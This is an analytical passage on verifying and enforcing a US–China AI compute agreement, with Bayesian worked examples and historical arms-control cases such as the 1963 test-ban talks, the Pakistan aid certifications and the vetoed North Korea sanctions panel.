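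These methods will become weaker if AI systems take over most of the research. A secret project would then need few human experts who might reveal it, and anyone with a capable model could copy it and run it on a small number of chips. Companies already use software to detect forbidden requests to their models, and they could extend it to detect requests for AI research. But to rule out automated research, governments would have to monitor almost every cluster able to run such a model, including many far too small to find from the air.

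Monitoring researchers this closely could also be abused by governments, which Scher warns might use it for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Software that showed inspectors only suspected violations would reduce this risk, but inspectors would still need a way to confirm that it had reviewed all the code and that nobody had manipulated it.

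## Weighing the evidence when enforcers may not want to find a breach

Chip counts, satellite images and re-runs of declared work can all suggest a breach that never happened or miss a real one. Someone has to weigh these signals together and decide whether a breach occurred, and that person's government may not want them to find one.

### What one alarm means

Suppose analysts start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a country has a secret data centre. Their monitoring has an 80% chance of raising an alarm if the data centre exists, and a 5% chance of raising one if it doesn't. All these numbers are invented. In 1,000 such cases, 100 countries would be cheating, and 80 of them would set off the alarm. So would 45 of the 900 honest countries. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore:

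80 ÷ (80 + 45) = 64%

In the other 875 cases there would be no alarm. Twenty of those countries would be cheating, or about 2%.

The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate. After the same alarm, an analyst who initially put the chance of a breach at 1% would raise it to 14%, and one who started at 30% would raise it to 87%. Two governments can therefore agree on how reliable a satellite image is and still disagree about whether to accuse anyone. Real detection rates are also hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten note that outsiders can't easily estimate what intelligence agencies achieve by combining their methods.

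### When two alarms are really one

A second method with the same error rates can add a lot of information or none.

| Result of the second method, after a first alarm | Chance of a secret data centre |
|---|---|
| Alarm, from independent evidence | 97% |
| Alarm, from partly shared evidence | 76% |
| Alarm, from the same evidence | 64% |
| No alarm, from independent evidence | 27% |

The second row assumes that, after the first alarm, the second sounds 90% of the time if the country is cheating and 50% if it is honest. Analysts can multiply the strengths of two alarms only if the mistake behind one would not also cause the other.

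Many reports can come from a single source, so an analyst should trace each report back to whoever first saw or measured something, and count the sources rather than the reports. American intelligence agencies failed to allow for this before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. They believed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and the Pentagon's intelligence agency had circulated almost 100 reports from one Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up.

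*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls its six layers of evidence "largely independent". This is fair for power meter readings and spies' reports, which would rarely contain the same error. But whistleblower reports and interviews rely on the same staff, and network taps and power meters both depend on the operator letting inspectors into the building.

### What a 64% chance justifies

Acting against an honest country is a mistake, and so is ignoring a cheat. If a response would stop the cheating, it is worth making when the chance of a breach is higher than:

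cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly doing nothing)

Suppose that ignoring a secret data centre would do 20 units of harm. A needless inspection would do 1 unit, so a 5% chance of a breach is enough to justify one. Sanctions on an honest country would do 20 units, which raises the threshold to 50%, and a military attack on one would do 180, which raises it to 90%. A 64% chance of a breach would then justify an inspection and perhaps temporary sanctions, but not an attack. Governments that have only severe responses will tend to do nothing about moderately strong evidence.

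### Would the United States or China cheat?

The starting estimate for an AI agreement depends mainly on whether either of its two main parties would try a covert project. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A assumes that both sides will cheat as hard as they can. That is a sensible way to test a design, but it isn't a forecast. In *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project says that many of its team had different intuitions about covert projects.

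Some people expect little cheating. Governments would accept foreign audits of nearly all their chips only if AI seriously frightened them, and a frightened government has less reason to build a dangerous model in secret. Spies might well find a large secret project, and its discovery could lead to a military attack.

Others reply that fear affects where governments set the limit but not how tempted they are to exceed it. Whatever limit they choose, each could gain an advantage by secretly going a little further. A government might also start a covert project as insurance because it suspects its rival has one.

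There may also be more to gain from breaking a stricter agreement. Under Plan A, a small hidden project would struggle to catch up with the audited ones, but under a complete freeze the same project could eventually produce the most capable model in the world.

In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario presenting Plan A, one participant proposed keeping new methods secret but stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another objected that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient method, and each could use it without the other knowing. Secrecy would keep the method from smaller groups, but the two governments best able to hide a project would still have it.

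Neither the United States nor China has an obviously stronger motive to cheat. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a deal that let China catch up might be unacceptable in Washington, while one that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. By the same logic, the United States would be more tempted to cheat on the first deal and China on the second. American officials would face a freer press, but they could also draw on more chips and a large classified budget.

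History suggests that the starting estimate of the chance of a breach should not be close to zero, since Soviet leaders approved a larger germ-weapons programme months before signing the treaty that banned it. But history can't provide a precise figure for AI, so an analyst should show the result for several starting estimates. Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends more on the evidence or on the initial suspicion.

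### Three inspections or seven

Even governments that agree on the probabilities have to decide how much doubt to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that in the test-ban talks of early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Two years earlier the United States had asked for as many as 20, and it lowered its demand partly because methods of detecting tests had improved.

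The difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose 50 tremors a year looked suspicious, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. They would have a 28% chance of visiting the site of at least one test with three inspections and a 55% chance with seven. They could improve both figures by visiting the most suspicious tremors first, but they would still miss some tests, and a government could not determine by measurement whether that was acceptable.

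Opponents of a nuclear test ban exploited doubts about detection. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, though the usefulness of this technique depended on the rock, the digging and what else outsiders might notice. Daley describes how opponents chose the assumptions that made evasion look easiest, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be.

The treaty signed that August left out underground tests, and the two countries went on to carry out more than a thousand of them. A ban with only three inspections might have missed a few secret tests, but it would have forbidden all the open ones. Other disputes remained, so accepting Khrushchev's figure of three might not have produced such a ban.

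Negotiators of a compute limit would have to agree on how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect, how likely they must be to detect it, and how soon. Daley recommends running joint tests beforehand, using agreed assumptions about how someone might cheat, and publishing the range of uncertainty. An international group of scientists did similar work on detecting nuclear tests, but it took two decades. An official who keeps demanding more certainty but won't say how much would be enough may oppose the agreement itself.

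### What follows detection

In a January 1961 article on what happens after inspectors catch a violator, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. He had studied the problem for RAND in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960).

A violator's chance of being punished is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that anyone responds. If these are 80% and 25%, the chance of punishment is only 20%, and the penalty must be more than four times the gain to deter the violation. Better sensors that raised detection to 95% would reduce the necessary penalty to about 3.2 times the gain. Doubling the chance of a response to 50% would reduce it to 1.5 times, so in this example stronger political will would improve deterrence much more than better sensors would.

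*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains Iklé's two kinds of military response. Restorative measures return both sides to where they would have been without the agreement. They deter poorly, because a cheat who is caught ends up no worse off. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures go further, but the injured country has to pay for them and risk an arms race.

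With AI, even restoring the balance would be difficult. The injured country could start its own forbidden training run, but the violator would have a head start and could copy its finished model within minutes. Daley writes that discovering the violation at that stage provides information but not a warning.

Iklé expected countries injured by a violation to hold back from responding if other policies mattered more to them. Roberts found that this problem had grown as treaties took in more countries. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in making North Korea comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as did East Asian governments in making Iraq comply. Governments also found it harder to agree on evidence. In the 1980s the United States failed to persuade many of its allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Afghanistan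 and South-East Asia. Roberts suspects that some governments argue about evidence because it is easier than imposing penalties.

Roberts found few cases in which a violator returned to compliance without a change of regime. Libya became a partial exception in 2003, when it gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, although it kept some chemical weapons hidden. Roberts also treated illicit Iraqi weapons programmes as an established fact, but searchers found no active production after the 2003 invasion. Enforcers can ruin an agreement by failing to punish a violator or by punishing a violation that didn't happen.

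### When officials would rather not use what they know

From 1985, American law barred most aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. American intelligence had strong evidence that Pakistan was close to a bomb. But Pakistan was the main route for American weapons to the Afghans fighting the Soviet army, and presidents issued the certificate every year through 1989. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and the president did not issue one in 1990. Pakistan may not have assembled a complete device in the earlier years, so the certificates could have been literally true. Still, the timing suggests that the war influenced how generously officials read the evidence.

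Silence from such a government should therefore reassure outsiders less. In the worked example, suppose officials announce only a quarter of their alarms, whether real or false. Their silence then lowers the chance of a secret data centre from 10% to about 8%, compared with 2% if they announced every alarm. If they never announce alarms about a particular ally, their silence provides no evidence about whether that ally is complying.

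A government can also stop others from looking for breaches. In 2009 the UN Security Council set up a panel of experts to investigate breaches of its sanctions on North Korea. Russia had supported the sanctions, but by early 2024 the panel was examining reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons for its war in Ukraine, a trade the sanctions forbade. On 28 March Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen members voted to keep it, and China abstained. In one of its last reports, the panel found that debris from the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv came from a North Korean missile.

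The sanctions stayed in force, but the panel closed on 30 April. Russia complained that the panel relied on biased Western information and that the sanctions had no end date. The panel did depend on what governments told it, but Russia could have sought different experts or rules of evidence. Russia also had a clear motive to avoid an investigation. Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own monitoring team that October. The team can publish what it finds, but it has no UN mandate, and Russia can more easily dismiss it as partisan.

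### Who should collect and judge the evidence?

A rival usually has the strongest motive to look for a breach. For 13 years American inspectors lived beside a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while their counterparts did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that two-country treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time.

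Rivals also have a motive to spy. Daley describes a cycle in which a country restricts access because it fears espionage, the restrictions leave its rival with more doubt, so the rival demands more access. A rival might also overlook an undeclared data centre in return for a trade concession, or because it has one of its own.

An independent secretariat, with its own international staff, would have less reason to make such bargains, and governments would find it harder to dismiss its findings as political. But it would struggle to recruit. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. And if a council whose members hold vetoes must regularly renew its mandate, a single veto could end it, as happened to the North Korea panel.

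The automatic inspections that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would not require a government to make an accusation, but they would send inspectors to many honest sites. If two of 1,000 data centres were cheating and the alarm had the error rates in the worked example, inspectors would make about 50 needless visits for every one or two justified ones. A remote check before each visit would help. Someone would still have to decide what the findings meant, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for making compute visible without providing procedures for such decisions.

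Rodriguez and Cox explain that under Plan A each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified the results. National regulators may face pressure from companies, local officials or their own government. In 2016, environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality monitors to lower the pollution readings. Foreign inspectors would therefore need their own instruments, or at least a way to detect tampering.

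Published raw data would let outsiders find what officials had ignored. Paul Conlon needed only two sets of official numbers for his comparison of Jordan's oil figures. Governments could publish chip totals and lists of inspected sites without revealing much about their models. But Daley warns that more detailed records could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments or the reliability of a country's computers, and that a rival could store the data and analyse it later with better AI. Publication would also help cheats learn what inspectors miss.

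Whistleblowers can bypass officials who want to suppress a finding, provided they can report to someone else. Scher and Thiergart think human sources, including spies and whistleblowers, could be useful within a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* favours confidential reports on a narrow range of subjects, which would limit the exposure of legitimate secrets. But a government may treat a report to a foreign inspector as espionage, and an agreement can do little to protect a whistleblower whose family is still in the country. A report may also be mistaken or malicious, so it should usually lead to an inspection before any penalty.

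Penalties fixed in advance could reduce the delay after detection. Daley suggests graduated penalties, starting with stricter inspections or a temporary loss of market access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as itself a breach, since refusal is much easier to prove than a secret training run. But as the Pakistani case shows, a government that decides whether a breach has occurred may avoid finding one if the fixed penalty would harm its own interests.

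The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran dealt with part of this problem by ensuring that a veto could not protect Iran. If a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. The procedure restored the sanctions formally but could not make every country enforce them, and Russia and China refused to recognise them.

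Regular reviews of the sponsor's own enforcement would help with evidence that never becomes public. Reviewers could publish how many alarms officials received, how many they investigated and how long each case took, which would help outsiders judge how strongly a lack of reported breaches suggests compliance. But the sponsor might choose a friendly reviewer or classify the findings, and officials judged on the number of cases they open might make weak accusations. Reviews can also come too late. The Bingham report on Rhodesian oil appeared almost 13 years after Britain banned the trade. An agreement could require a review every year and let the other parties choose the reviewer, although a sponsor with something to hide would probably resist both terms.
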